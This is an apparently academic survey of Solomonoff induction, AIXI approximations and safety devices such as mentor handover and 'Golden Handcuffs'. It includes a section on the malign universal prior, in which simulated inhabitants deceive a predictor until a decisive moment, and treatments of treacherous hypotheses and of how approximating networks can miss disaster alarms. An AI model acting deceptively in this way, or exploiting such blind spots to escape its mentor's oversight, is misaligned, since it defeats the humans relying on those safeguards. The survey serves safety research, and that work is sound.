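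Suppose x records the results of next year's 100 matches between evenly matched teams. A rival whose code happens to contain those results can beat M^q by about 100 bits. Adding an endless string of random digits to a rival's code gives it no advantage, although an older bound based on the length of p would have allowed an unlimited one. A companion theorem shows that a short program cannot create an advantage like the first rival's, because a program of r bits produces predictors with, on average, at most about r bits of extra information about the data.

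This is a better way to choose a machine than appealing to naturalness. It implies that nobody with the same information could predict much better than M^q, but not that M^q will predict well. Sterkenburg's chapter appeared before the theorem but raises doubts that apply to it. He argues that simplicity plays no real role in Solomonoff's theory, and that the predictor is reliable because every hypothesis has some weight. Weighting programs by many other distributions gives the same class of universal priors as weighting them by coin flips, and under those distributions a program with a high weight need not be short.

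Ebtekar and colleagues concede part of this. They note that one can read any prior as a preference for short descriptions in some code, so they give up on absolute simplicity. Their proof also uses the property Sterkenburg identifies, since it requires M^q to give the rival's predictions a fixed share of the weight. A different weighting would satisfy the same bound with a different constant. The theorem therefore justifies favouring short programs only insofar as this keeps the constant small. That is weaker than a general defence of Occam's razor, but it may be all a designer needs.

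A more serious limitation for safe agents is that the theorem concerns only prediction. If an agent with a dogmatic prior never departs from "do nothing", it receives data that ν and ξ predict equally well. The prior's loss then exceeds the ordinary mixture's by less than one bit, however long the agent runs. The agent would pass any test based on the regret bound while continuing to do nothing.

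Held information would also change what the safety devices cover. If q contains a trained detector, a test for "someone has been seriously hurt" could be short, and Golden Handcuffs could then cover such events with a smaller L. But many useful achievements would also have shorter descriptions, and the device would hold the agent back from those just as firmly. Two companies running the same code with different archives would therefore have different guarantees.

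No computer can run M^q either, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave versions with a time limit to future work. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains that two common defenses of Solomonoff's theory conflict. Defenders usually answer the objection that the prior depends on the choice of reference machine by pointing out that different priors converge with more data, and the objection that the prior can't be computed by pointing to computable approximations. But these approximations do not always converge, so a builder who uses one can't count on more data to remove the effects of the starting language.

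### Hypotheses with inhabitants

The bad priors discussed so far come from an unlucky or hostile choice of machine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior may be dangerous even with an ordinary machine. Mark Xu developed the argument with further examples in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020).

Suppose people use the universal prior to predict a camera's data and base important decisions on the predictions. One hypothesis describes the laws of physics and the camera's position. But the prior also includes programs that simulate other universes, and in some of these, life may evolve and last long enough to control much of its surroundings. These beings might work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior, and that some easily described part of their universe serves as the output of a program simulating it. They could write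 the camera's data there, correctly at first, and change it when a decision matters to them.

Whether this works depends on the lengths involved. The numbers here are invented.

| Bits needed for | Physics and the camera | Universe with inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state | 500 | 500 |
| Place to read the data | 200 | 50 |
| Choosing this camera among all possible targets | 0 | 100 |
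| Total | 700 | 650 |

The last figure is included because the inhabitants have to divide their output among everything they want to influence. With these figures, their hypothesis has 2^50 (about 10^15) times the weight of the honest one. If choosing the camera took 170 bits instead of 100, their hypothesis would have about a millionth of the honest one's weight. Nobody can calculate the real figures with any confidence, which is a good reason to distrust strong conclusions on either side.

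The inhabitants can deceive a predictor only a limited number of times. The predictor's total excess loss over the honest hypothesis is at most 700 bits, so if each deception adds at least 10 bits, there can be at most 70 deceptions. That number is negligible over an endless run of predictions, but a single deception may do permanent harm if it affects an irreversible decision.

One reply is that the inhabitants do not know which part of their universe serves as the output, and their guesses can be no better than the prior. Christiano's side answers that the inhabitants need only beat random guessing, and that they can concentrate on important decisions, while the honest hypothesis has to specify where its camera is. Sceptics respond that a short program could directly select data that somebody is likely to care about, without simulating a civilisation first. The dispute again depends on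 which program is shorter, which nobody has settled.

The forum post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a different objection. To steer the predictions, the inhabitants must understand the universal prior well enough to know what it will do with their output. They can't compute it, so the argument only works if controlling the prior takes less power than using it. A commenter in the same discussion replies that such gaps are common because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency, and that the hostile hypothesis only has to run a more efficient algorithm than the predictor that contains it.

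A strict time limit would exclude any program that simulates a universe until life evolves. A speed prior would penalise such a program, by about 166 bits for a simulation of 10^50 steps, but a benign hypothesis that simulated physics in full would also be heavily penalised. Neither measure excludes a fast program that contains a capable planner with its own aims and predicts well until the planner has something to gain by predicting badly. Approximation gives firm assurance against such programs only if the remaining hypotheses are too small to contain a planner, as in a mixture of models that use only the last few dozen bits. Such a mixture may also be too small to represent the disasters that a pessimistic agent needs to consider.

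The safe designs withstand hostile hypotheses better than AIXI does. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it, so a treacherous model can't make it take an action that the true demonstrator's model rules out, as long as that model is still among the leading ones. In Golden Handcuffs, hostile hypotheses have doomsday twins too, so the optimizing policy can't be the first to cause a simple enough catastrophe, even if hostile hypotheses hold most of the weight. They could still steer it towards harms that take longer to describe.

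### Testing one design under several priors

An experimenter can measure much of this in worlds small enough for exact calculation. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, and a computer can run all of them with a time limit. The experimenter would keep the world, the mentor and L fixed and change only the language. One language could give the catastrophe a short name, another could make its description 10 bits longer, and a third could contain the "do nothing" dogma.

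For each language, the experimenter would record whether the agent ever caused the catastrophe before the mentor did, how often the mentor took over, and how much more reward the agent earned than the mentor could. The last measurement would show whether the agent was safe only because it copied its mentor. By the theorem, 10 extra bits require an L about a thousand times as large. If accidents began only when L was far below that level, the bound would be loose, and the agent would be safer than the theorem guarantees.

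The same setup could test how an agent handles a treacherous hypothesis, one that predicts perfectly until a chosen step and then wrongly predicts a high reward for the harmful action. The experimenter would give this hypothesis a thousand times the weight of the true one. An ordinary reward maximiser should then take the harmful action. The experiment would show whether the safety device prevents this, and whether it still does after the experimenter shortens the list of hypotheses to save computing time.

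A trained network has no explicit reference machine, but its architecture, starting weights and training data play a similar role. To test their effect, an experimenter would train the same design several times with different choices and compare the resulting agents on unfamiliar, irreversible decisions. Similar accuracy on familiar data would be weak evidence, since a dogmatic agent predicts its own narrow experience well. Even if none of 20 independently trained agents failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

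Hand-picked languages and data sets will miss the worst cases, so researchers should also search for them. A natural measure of robustness is the number of bits by which the language has to change before the device fails or the agent becomes useless. For AIXI and the "do nothing" dogma, an interpreter of 7 bits in one direction is enough, and a safe design ought to require considerably more.

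## Small universal agents that have been run

Running a universal agent requires a set of hypotheses that a computer can handle. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first practical agent modelled directly on AIXI. To reduce computation, their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's universal prior with context tree weighting (CTW) and its exact planning with Monte Carlo tree search.

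### Context tree weighting

The agent writes its actions, observations and rewards as one long string of bits. Each CTW hypothesis is a tree of questions about the latest bits. The first question is what the last bit was. Depending on the answer, the tree either ends there or continues with the bit before, down to a maximum depth D. Each end point holds a count of the 0s (a) and 1s (b) that have followed this context, and gives the next 1 a probability of

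(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

Every choice between stopping and continuing halves a tree's prior weight, so small trees start with more. There are 677 trees of depth 4 or less, and at depth 32 their number has about 760 million digits. CTW doesn't list them. It stores the counts for all contexts in one large tree and works from the bottom up:

P(node) = ½ · P(bits counted at the node) + ½ · P(left branch) · P(right branch).

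The first term covers the trees that stop at this node, and the second covers those that continue. With a maximum depth of 32, a new bit changes only the 33 nodes on one path, yet the value at the root is the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees.

With D = 1 and the string 0 10101010, the first 0 only provides a context. The tree without questions has counted four 0s and four 1s, and gives the last eight bits a probability of about 0.001. The tree that uses the previous bit has counted only 1s after a 0 and only 0s after a 1, and gives the same eight bits a probability of about 0.075. Both trees started with a weight of one half, so the second now has 70 times the weight of the first, and the mixture gives a probability of 0.89 that the next bit is 1.

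Veness and colleagues' agent uses a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. Actions appear in the contexts, but the agent doesn't predict them.

These hypotheses are the laws of finite span that Carnap used to answer Putnam. No tree can capture a pattern on the prime-numbered positions, or any effect of something that happened more than D bits ago. In the largest test, a version of Pac-Man, each move takes 26 bits and D is 96, so the context for each prediction covers less than four moves.

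### Planning from a sample of futures

With Pac-Man's four actions and 65,536 possible observations, looking four moves ahead exactly would mean considering about 5 × 10^21 futures, before counting different rewards. The agent samples a few hundred instead. Each simulation has four steps:

1. Start from the present and follow the search tree built so far. At each decision, take the action with the highest sum of its average reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and a bonus, C · √(log T / Tₐ). Here T counts the visits to this situation, Tₐ counts the times the search has tried the action there, and C sets the taste for exploration.
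2. On reaching a situation that is not yet in the tree, add it.
3. Continue with random actions up to the planning horizon, drawing every percept from the CTW mixture.
4. Use the total reward to update the average at every situation along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best average. As the number of simulations grows, the averages converge to the values exact planning would give.

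Sampling works better for a reward maximiser than for a cautious agent. Suppose the mixture assigns a dangerous action a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. Even if 500 simulations all tried that action, there would be a 61% chance that none contained the disaster.

### What the first agent learned

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine small problems, using a workstation with eight processor cores. The agent needed these resources to play near-optimally on six of them.

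| Problem | Moves of experience | Simulations per move | Seconds per move | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid with an invisible goal | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tiger: listen, then choose a door | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger: also stand up first | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| Noughts and crosses against random play | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
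| Kuhn poker, with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock and then play paper, which earns exactly 0.25 per round. Finding this strategy requires planning, because scissors has no immediate advantage. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method that averages random continuations, the result fell to 0.20. In Extended Tiger, the same change lowered the result from 3.97 to −0.97.

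The agent played a version of Pac-Man that has about 10^60 states and shows the player only its immediate surroundings. No one knows the best strategy for this version. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

This is evidence that an agent combining an exact mixture over a vast class with sampled planning can learn several different tasks without being redesigned for each. But the agent learned largely by acting at random, with a probability that started near 1 and slowly declined. In Extended Tiger, about 39,000 of the first 50,000 moves would have been random. The accompanying theorem on long-run performance assumes that no mistake is permanent, which rules out traps.

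### Other hypotheses, other behaviour

Aslanides and colleagues ran AIXI and several variants in small mazes, using hypotheses designed for mazes instead of CTW. In their standard test, a 10-by-10 maze had one hidden tile that gave 100 points with probability 0.75, while each ordinary step subtracted one point. Each agent ran 600 simulations per decision and planned six moves ahead. They averaged the results over 50 runs per agent.

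One version of the agent knew everything about the maze except the location of the tile, so it had 100 hypotheses. Another was also uncertain about the walls and the payout probabilities. The less informed agent explored more and earned significantly more reward, because the better informed one was more likely to get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

Thompson sampling, another of the variants, picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it for a while. Unlike AIXI, it is proven optimal in the long run in general environments, but it did worse than AIXI in the mazes. When the chosen hypothesis placed the reward more than six moves away, the reward was beyond the planner's horizon and the agent did nothing useful. A longer horizon and equal computing time narrowed the gap. A theorem that ranks ideal agents therefore does not reliably predict how their approximations will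 rank.

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) describes an agent that uses a different kind of hypothesis. It replaces CTW's questions about recent bits with yes-or-no questions about the whole history, such as whether infections in some group have passed a given level. The main test was a simulated epidemic among 1,133 people, linked by 5,451 connections taken from an email network. Each person has one of four infection states and one of three levels of immunity, so there are about 10^1222 possible situations. The agent sees only imperfect test results. It has 11 actions, with which it can vaccinate or quarantine parts of the population or do nothing.

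The agent started with 1,489 questions, too many to use together. A selection procedure tried 500 random groups of eight and kept the questions that helped to predict rewards. With a weak vaccine, the agent learned to quarantine people almost constantly and ended the epidemic quickly. With a strong vaccine, it mostly vaccinated and added quarantine at well-chosen moments. When a standard selection method replaced the new one, the agent learned nothing useful.

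Even the successful agent kept vaccinating people who already had the highest level of immunity. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that none of the 1,489 questions contained enough information to reveal the waste, so more data would not have helped. This kind of selection also raises a safety concern. A question that would identify a disaster that has never happened does not help predict reward in the data so far, so the procedure has no basis for keeping it.

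*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes an agent that can be given missing hypotheses while it runs. A new hypothesis has no record of predictions, so the agent treats it as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the existing mixture. If the operator gives it a prior weight of 0.1, compared with a total of 1 for the others, it starts with a share of 1/11, however long the agent has been running. Its share then rises or falls according to how well it predicts rewards. In epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to useful new hypotheses.

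An operator could use this method to add a model of a hazard that the designers forgot. If the new model makes the same predictions as the mixture until the hazard occurs, ordinary experience will never reduce its share of the mixture. But memory is limited, so a new model may have to replace an old one permanently. Someone would have to protect the hazard models from removal.

### An agent that predicts its own returns

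All these agents predict what the world will do and then plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that skips both steps and instead predicts the return of each possible action, which is the total discounted reward over the next H steps. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random.

The return from an action is not known until H steps later. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, with N at least H. Each is used once every N steps, so the return from its last use is complete by the time it is used again.

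Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0 there are settings with which, with probability 1,

lim sup (V* − V) ≤ ε,

where V is the agent's expected future reward and V* is the best available from the same point. The condition is that each predictor's hypotheses include the true probabilities of the returns. These depend on how AIQI itself behaves, and so on the predictors. This is the grain-of-truth condition.

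The theorem requires much more demanding settings than Kim and Lee used in their experiments. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it requires a τ of at most 0.0001, at least 10,000 levels of return, an H of 917 and 1,307 predictors. Kim and Lee used 2 to 12 CTW predictors, 9 to 13 levels and a τ of at least 0.01.

Kim and Lee compared AIQI with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, with eight random seeds each, and plotted reward against computing time. AIQI did better in all three games. It does no search, so it could make 100,000 moves while the older agent made 10,000. To keep the running time manageable, Kim and Lee shortened the older agent's runs and cut its simulations in the grid to 40 per move, compared with 200 in the other two games.

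This is a fair test of what each agent can do with little computation, but it doesn't show that AIQI eventually plays better. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play with orders of magnitude more computation. In Kuhn poker, for instance, Veness and colleagues gave it five million moves.

AIQI is fast, but it is a poor starting point for a safe agent because its random exploration never stops. If one of four actions were fatal and τ were 0.01, the agent would choose that action by accident after 400 steps on average. The theorem would still hold afterwards, because V* would then be as low as V.

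It would also be hard to teach AIQI through a mentor. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing "left" throughout an episode, 0 for starting with left and then deviating, and 0.2 for starting with anything else. A mentor who starts with left keeps choosing it to the end only one time in ten. From that record AIQI learns that starting with left yields 0.1 on average, so it keeps choosing something else, even though it could itself choose left throughout. Kim and Lee use an example of this kind to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, can fail to learn the best policy from someone else's behaviour.

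### Adding a safety device

None of these experiments tested a safe design. The agents had no mentor to call and no pessimistic planning rule, and their designers measured reward, exploration or computing time. Cohen and colleagues did run their imitator with the three restaurant clients, but with an explicit list of possible demonstrators instead of CTW.

CTW provides a little caution by default. If an action has been harmless n times in a context, the counts for that context give harm a probability of 1/(2n + 2) next time. In Golden Handcuffs with L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent doom is enough to make the agent call the mentor. If the agent relied on these counts alone, it would need about 250 harmless examples in every context before it could act by itself. After that it would act freely, even if the action first caused harm on the thousandth try.

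A designer can add doomsday worlds, which would cover such cases. As Veness and colleagues point out, a weighted average of two mixtures is also a mixture over all the hypotheses in both. A doomsday world could reuse the existing CTW predictions until a small trigger machine fires, so it would need no context trees of its own.

A very small world with two buttons is enough to test this. Left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and right gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. If anyone presses left three times in a row, every later reward is 0. The mentor is a program that usually alternates between the buttons, sometimes presses left twice in a row, and never presses it a third time. If it adds the second press one time in ten, it averages about 0.71 per step. The best safe pattern (left, left, right) averages 0.77, so the agent has room to improve on its mentor.

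The experimenter would add every trigger machine, up to a certain size, that reads only the sequence of presses. Suppose the doomsday worlds share 10% of the initial weight equally.

| States in the trigger machine | Number of machines | L needed if only one of them fires |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 1,280 |
| 3 | 5,832 | 117,000 |
| 4 | 1 million | 21 million |
| 5 | 310 million | 6 billion |

Recognising three left presses in a row takes four states. The theory therefore predicts that with machines of up to three states, the agent will have no warning about the third press, and CTW will predict as much reward from it as from any other left press. With four states and a large enough L, the agent should never be the first to make that press.

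The experiment should compare at least four agents: ordinary MC-AIXI-CTW with random exploration, the same agent with exploration only by the mentor, and Golden Handcuffs with exact and with sampled planning. Sampling will probably disable the Golden Handcuffs mechanism. With a million doomsday worlds, each has about a 10^(−7) share of the probability, so 500 simulations would almost never include the relevant one. A possible remedy is to add up the shares of all the machines that each action would fire, and to use sampling only for ordinary rewards. This sum would take little computation because most machines would fire during the mentor's early demonstrations and drop out.

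The results that matter for each size of model class are first-time harms, reward compared with the mentor's, and calls to the mentor. Three hundred runs without a harm would put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The experimenter should record who made the fatal press and who made the two before it. Testing a second mentor that always presses left first when it takes over would show how often the agent leaves a mentor in a position where the mentor's usual behaviour is fatal.

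Scheduled rollouts and alarms need separate counts. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rollout schedule alone would take up about 29% of the steps around step 100,000. The theorem gives almost no guidance on alarms, because with L at 21 million and a prior weight of one in a thousand for the true world, it allows about 1.5 billion alarm steps, far more than the whole run. Counting alarms at two, three, four and five states would show whether the mentor's work grows anywhere near as fast as L, which rises by a factor of about five million over that range.

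## Neural networks as approximations of the universal prior

Context tree weighting computes an exact mixture, but only over patterns in the last few dozen bits. Large neural networks predict text, code and images far beyond that range, although nobody can write down which hypotheses they weigh, if any. Ebtekar and colleagues see evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. If they do, a network might replace the universal prior in a design such as Golden Handcuffs, without anyone having to list its hypotheses.

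### Close on average or close everywhere

Let ξ be the ideal mixture and ρ the network. One way to compare them is by average loss. Draw data x from ξ and count how many more bits the network loses than the ideal does:

η = expected value of log(ξ(x) / ρ(x)).

This gap is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two agree on all data that ξ can produce.

A stricter comparison looks at every history h and every possible next percept e, and requires

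ρ(e | h) ≥ ξ(e | h) / k

for some modest factor k. A network that meets this condition never underestimates any event by more than a factor of k. The safety devices need this kind of closeness, because they respond to disasters that have very little weight in the mixture.

Training adjusts a network's internal weights to lower its average log loss, and on data from ξ no predictor has a lower expected loss than ξ itself. The two-button example shows how this can teach a network to predict like a mixture. Suppose a network trains on millions of games with random button presses, and each game takes place in "Coin", "Left pays" or "Right pays" according to the prior weights, without the network being told which. Among the games where a first press on the left pays 0, four in five are "Coin" games and one in five are "Right pays" games. A press on the right then pays in 60% of them, so the network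 minimises its loss by predicting 0.6. This is exactly the mixture's forecast, though the network has no list of hypotheses.

### Training on random programs

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the three worlds with random computer programs. They generated programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept up to 256 symbols of output from an alphabet of 17. The networks learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it. With unlimited data, program length and running time, a large enough network, trained perfectly, would converge to a version of Solomonoff's predictor, but Grau-Moya and colleagues call the assumptions about the network and its training unrealistic.

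They compared five kinds of network in three sizes. The two most successful were the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design that reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory. They trained each network on 64 million sequences. The data came from random programs and two other sources.

| Source of the sequences | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
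| Random context trees of depth up to 24 | Context tree weighting, the exact optimum | The largest Transformer and LSTM matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers | The correct answers | The largest Transformer did best |
| Random programs | An upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss | All the networks beat it |

The match with context tree weighting is the strongest of these results because the right answer there is known exactly. Half of the random trees contain no questions and amount to a biased coin, so the networks could do well on average while failing on deep trees. Grau-Moya and colleagues checked for this and found that performance was about the same at every tree depth, though the networks had more difficulty with contexts of medium length.

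For random programs, nobody can compute the ideal forecast, so the baseline uses the program that generated each sequence, after removing instructions that cancel out. If that program has a prior probability of 2^(−60), the ideal predictor loses at most 60 bits on the program's output. The networks lost less than this bound, which is impressive because they had no access to the program. But the bound is loose. If the ideal predictor would lose 20 bits and a network lost 50, the network's loss would be below the bound but still 30 bits worse than the ideal.

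The Transformers trained only on random programs also did slightly better than chance on the 15 algorithmic tasks, which they had not been trained on. This suggests that they had learned some generally useful patterns. Grau-Moya and colleagues do not claim more than that, and say they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

Two limits of the experiment matter for safety. First, when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long, four times the training length, the Transformers failed and the LSTMs did best. A long-lived agent would soon have a history longer than any it trained on. Second, training used 64 million programs, so a particular program with a prior probability of 2^(−40) had about one chance in 17,000 of appearing even once. A network's forecast for such a program depends entirely on what it learned from other programs.

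Choosing the programs more carefully improves capability. Universality doesn't require weighting programs by coin flips, so Grau-Moya and colleagues could use a distribution that gave them 137 times as many interesting programs. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use a second network, the generator, to write programs for the learner. Both networks start from random weights. In each round, the generator proposes programs, a universal machine runs them, and the learner takes one training step on the outputs. The generator is rewarded when the learner makes progress, so it tends towards programs at the edge of what the learner can predict. It also trains on earlier programs to prevent forgetting, and on mutated ones to keep exploring.

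These methods complicate Golden Handcuffs, because any change in how often programs appear also changes the weight of every disaster, and therefore the L it needs. In the self-play method, the distribution keeps shifting during training, so the learner does not approximate one fixed prior. Doomsday worlds are programs that behave normally for, say, 200 symbols and then do something unforeseeable. They probably offer little learning progress, so the generator gets little reward for proposing them.

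### The bias of an untrained network

Training data cannot fully explain why a network predicts well on sequences unlike any in its training set. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that even samples from Solomonoff's distribution do not determine what a learner predicts on new inputs. Part of the explanation must lie in the network itself. A network's ability to represent almost any function is not a sufficient explanation, since histograms have that ability too.

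In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues measured this built-in preference in work that Sterkenburg discusses. They took a fully connected network that computes functions with yes-or-no inputs and answers, and set its weights at random. The probability P(f) of getting a particular function f roughly followed

P(f) ≈ 2^(−C(f)),

where C(f) is a measure of complexity based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. The result hardly depended on how they drew the random weights.

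Functions of seven yes-or-no inputs illustrate how strong such a bias is. Each function is a table of 128 yes-or-no answers, so there are 2^128 of them, and without bias each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39). If the formula held exactly, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would turn up about once in a million draws.

A prior based on a compressor favors simplicity, but it measures simplicity differently from Solomonoff's prior. A short program can print the first million binary digits of π, yet a zip-type compressor can barely shorten them. If a disaster followed a pattern of this kind, the universal prior would give that pattern substantial weight, while the compressor-based prior would treat it as noise.

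Ebtekar and colleagues cite two theoretical results consistent with the measurement. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of possible weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Arthur Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a measure of the size of the weights in one common type of network is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that does the same job. It is unclear whether ordinary training minimises that measure. Ebtekar and colleagues also leave open whether the preference for narrow networks extends to all short programs.

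Sterkenburg finds the simplicity measurements interesting but objects to describing them as a step towards Solomonoff induction. In his view, they identify a particular bias that resembles a particular compression method. Since any predictor can count as an approximation of some universal prior, he thinks it is not very useful or even meaningful to call this one a stand-in for "the" universal prior.

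His objection is especially strong for safety devices, because a 20-bit difference between reference machines can decide whether a mentor takes over. A builder who is told that a network approximates Solomonoff induction therefore learns little about its alarms without also knowing the machine and the size of the error. Ebtekar and colleagues use the theory more modestly, as a baseline for understanding how real systems deviate from it.

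Compression also supports a different kind of evidence. If a trained network can be squeezed into few bits, it cannot have memorised much of its training data, so its performance should carry over to new data of the same kind. Scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the network compresses to C bits after training on m independent examples. In the simplest version of the argument, with probability at least 1 − δ,

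loss on new data ≤ training loss + √((C · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The proof gives each possible network a share of the failure probability δ in proportion to 2^(−C), so that the bound can hold for all of them at once. In 2024, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published compression-based bounds for large language models that are tight enough to be informative. Ebtekar and colleagues count this work among the signs that learning theory applies to practical networks.

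With a million bits, 100 million examples and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.06. A one-in-a-million event can change the average loss on this scale by at most 0.000001. The bound would also hold for a network that ignored the event.

### How a small average error can concentrate

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much a small gap η can increase a network's prediction error. They measure error as the sum of the squared errors in a predictor's probabilities over time. On average over all worlds, weighted by the prior, the network's error exceeds the ideal predictor's by at most 0.69 · η. But in a single world with prior weight w, the excess can be of order η/w. They prove that for infinitely many worlds, no bound can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

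The construction behind this result uses a world that always produces the same sequence, whose opening has a probability of, say, 2^(−20) under the ideal mixture. A second predictor copies the ideal one but replaces its next 1,000 forecasts after this opening with coin flips. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss when it is reached, and data from the mixture reach it with a probability of at most 2^(−20), so the total gap is at most 1,000 × 2^(−20), or about 0.001 bits.

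In the world that begins this way, the altered predictor guesses blindly 1,000 times in a row, and its squared errors add up to at least 500. If that world's weight is also close to 2^(−20), the ideal predictor's squared errors add up to at most about 14, however long it runs. Li and Teng used AI tools to draft their proofs and say that they checked them all. This part is short enough to verify by hand.

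In the same theory, the average error bound depends on the reference machine. If description lengths on two machines differ by at most c bits, switching machines can multiply the part of the bound that comes from approximation by up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. A network that closely approximates one universal prior may therefore approximate another poorly, even on average.

Finite training data can make things worse, because a learner may give zero probability to an event that is missing from its sample. In Li and Teng's example, a learner has to describe a fair coin but can choose only between "always 0" and "1 a quarter of the time". If every flip in the sample is 0, it chooses "always 0", and its expected log loss on new flips is infinite. In Golden Handcuffs, no value of L could make up for a learner giving a disaster zero probability. A network's usual output layer avoids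 exact zeros, but it can produce probabilities small enough to have the same practical effect.

### A missed handover

For example, suppose that a single action in Golden Handcuffs leads either to permanent disaster, with a reward of −L, or otherwise to a reward of 1, and that the designers have set L to 2^21, about two million. As before, V = 1 − (L + 1) · p, where p is the probability of disaster, and the mentor takes over when V is −1 or less.

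| | Ideal mixture | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 2^(−20) | 2^(−40) |
| Value V of the action | −1.000001 | 0.999998 |
| Who takes the step | Mentor | Optimizing policy |
| Log loss if nothing happens | 0.0000014 bits | about 10^(−12) bits |
| Log loss if disaster happens | 20 bits | 40 bits |

If the ideal's probabilities are right, the network's expected extra loss is 20 × 2^(−20) bits, minus the small amount it saves when nothing happens, or about 0.00002 bits per step. No ordinary benchmark would detect a difference that small. Yet the network assigns the action almost no risk, while the ideal agent would defer to the mentor.

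On a million steps of accident-free data, the network's total loss is about 1.4 bits lower than the ideal's, because the network gives the disaster so little probability. A developer who chose between the two models by their loss on such data would therefore pick the network, even though it misses the alarm.

This is probably the normal situation for Golden Handcuffs. True rewards never fall below 0, so a record of real experience contains no reward of −L. Training only on such records pushes the predicted probability of −L towards zero. The doomsday worlds therefore have to come from another source, such as random programs or examples that the designers add.

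Li and Teng's results give some support for adding examples to the training data. If a family of worlds makes up a share λ of that data, the approximation term in the error bound for that family is of order η/λ, however rare the family was before. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1%, this is 0.1, compared with about 1,000 for a single world of weight 2^(−20). The bound is an average over the family, so the network could still be wrong about one dangerous trigger among a million. The designers also have to know which family to add.

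Another suggestion is to change what the network minimises. If training penalises the square of a sequence's total log loss, large errors on rare sequences count for much more, and the approximation term grows only with the square root of η/w. But the bound also gains a term that grows slowly with sequence length, and η now measures the gap in the new objective, which may be harder to make small.

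### Testing the rare forecasts

The best starting point is a mixture that a computer can calculate exactly. An experimenter could repeat the context tree experiment with 10% of the training sequences drawn from doomsday worlds, each of which has a small trigger machine that reads the button presses. A training set of 64 million sequences would then contain 6.4 million doomsday sequences. Each of the roughly one million four-state machines would appear about six times, but at least 98% of the 310 million five-state machines would never appear.

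The experimenter would then take histories in which one of the missing machines is about to fire, and compare the network's probability of disaster with the exact one. This comparison doesn't require a disaster to happen. The experimenter would report the largest factor, k, by which the network underestimates that probability, since an average would again hide the failures that matter. If k were 8, the designers could compensate by making L eight times as large, but the bound on the mentor's working time would also grow eightfold. In the invented case above, k is 2^20, so L would have to rise from two million to about two trillion.

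Outside such small worlds, the exact probabilities are unknown, so the experimenter has to test calibration by counting events. If a network is well calibrated, events to which it gives a probability of one in a million should happen about 100 times in 100 million trials, which is enough to detect a large error. Testing forecasts of 2^(−40) with the same precision would take about 10^14 trials, so direct counting is infeasible there.

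A network can also seem well calibrated overall if it gives too much probability to accidents in familiar situations and too little in new ones, because the errors can cancel. Experimenters should therefore test calibration separately in situations where some simple condition becomes true for the first time. They should also search for histories that make the network underestimate a known hazard.

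Measuring k at several model sizes would show whether larger networks solve the problem. In Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments, average error fell as the networks grew, but k might not fall with it. Li and Teng's bound does little to rule this out, because for a world of weight 2^(−40) it becomes small only once the total gap η is well below 10^(−12) bits. If k fell steadily over many sizes, and on trigger machines absent from training, that would be good evidence for using a larger network. The tests at each size should include histories much longer than the training sequences, since the Transformer that matched the exact mixture at 256 symbols could not match it at 1,024.

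## Safety devices tried in running systems

The networks trained on random programs only made predictions. Other researchers have attached a safety device, or part of one, to systems that choose actions or write text. Their experiments are small, and none tests a complete design from the safety proofs.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not closeness to a human

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually penalise it for straying from the model they started with. That starting model, the base policy, has learned to predict human text, so an agent that stays close to it should behave roughly as people do. The usual measure of closeness is the KL divergence. For an agent's policy π and a base policy β,

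KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)),

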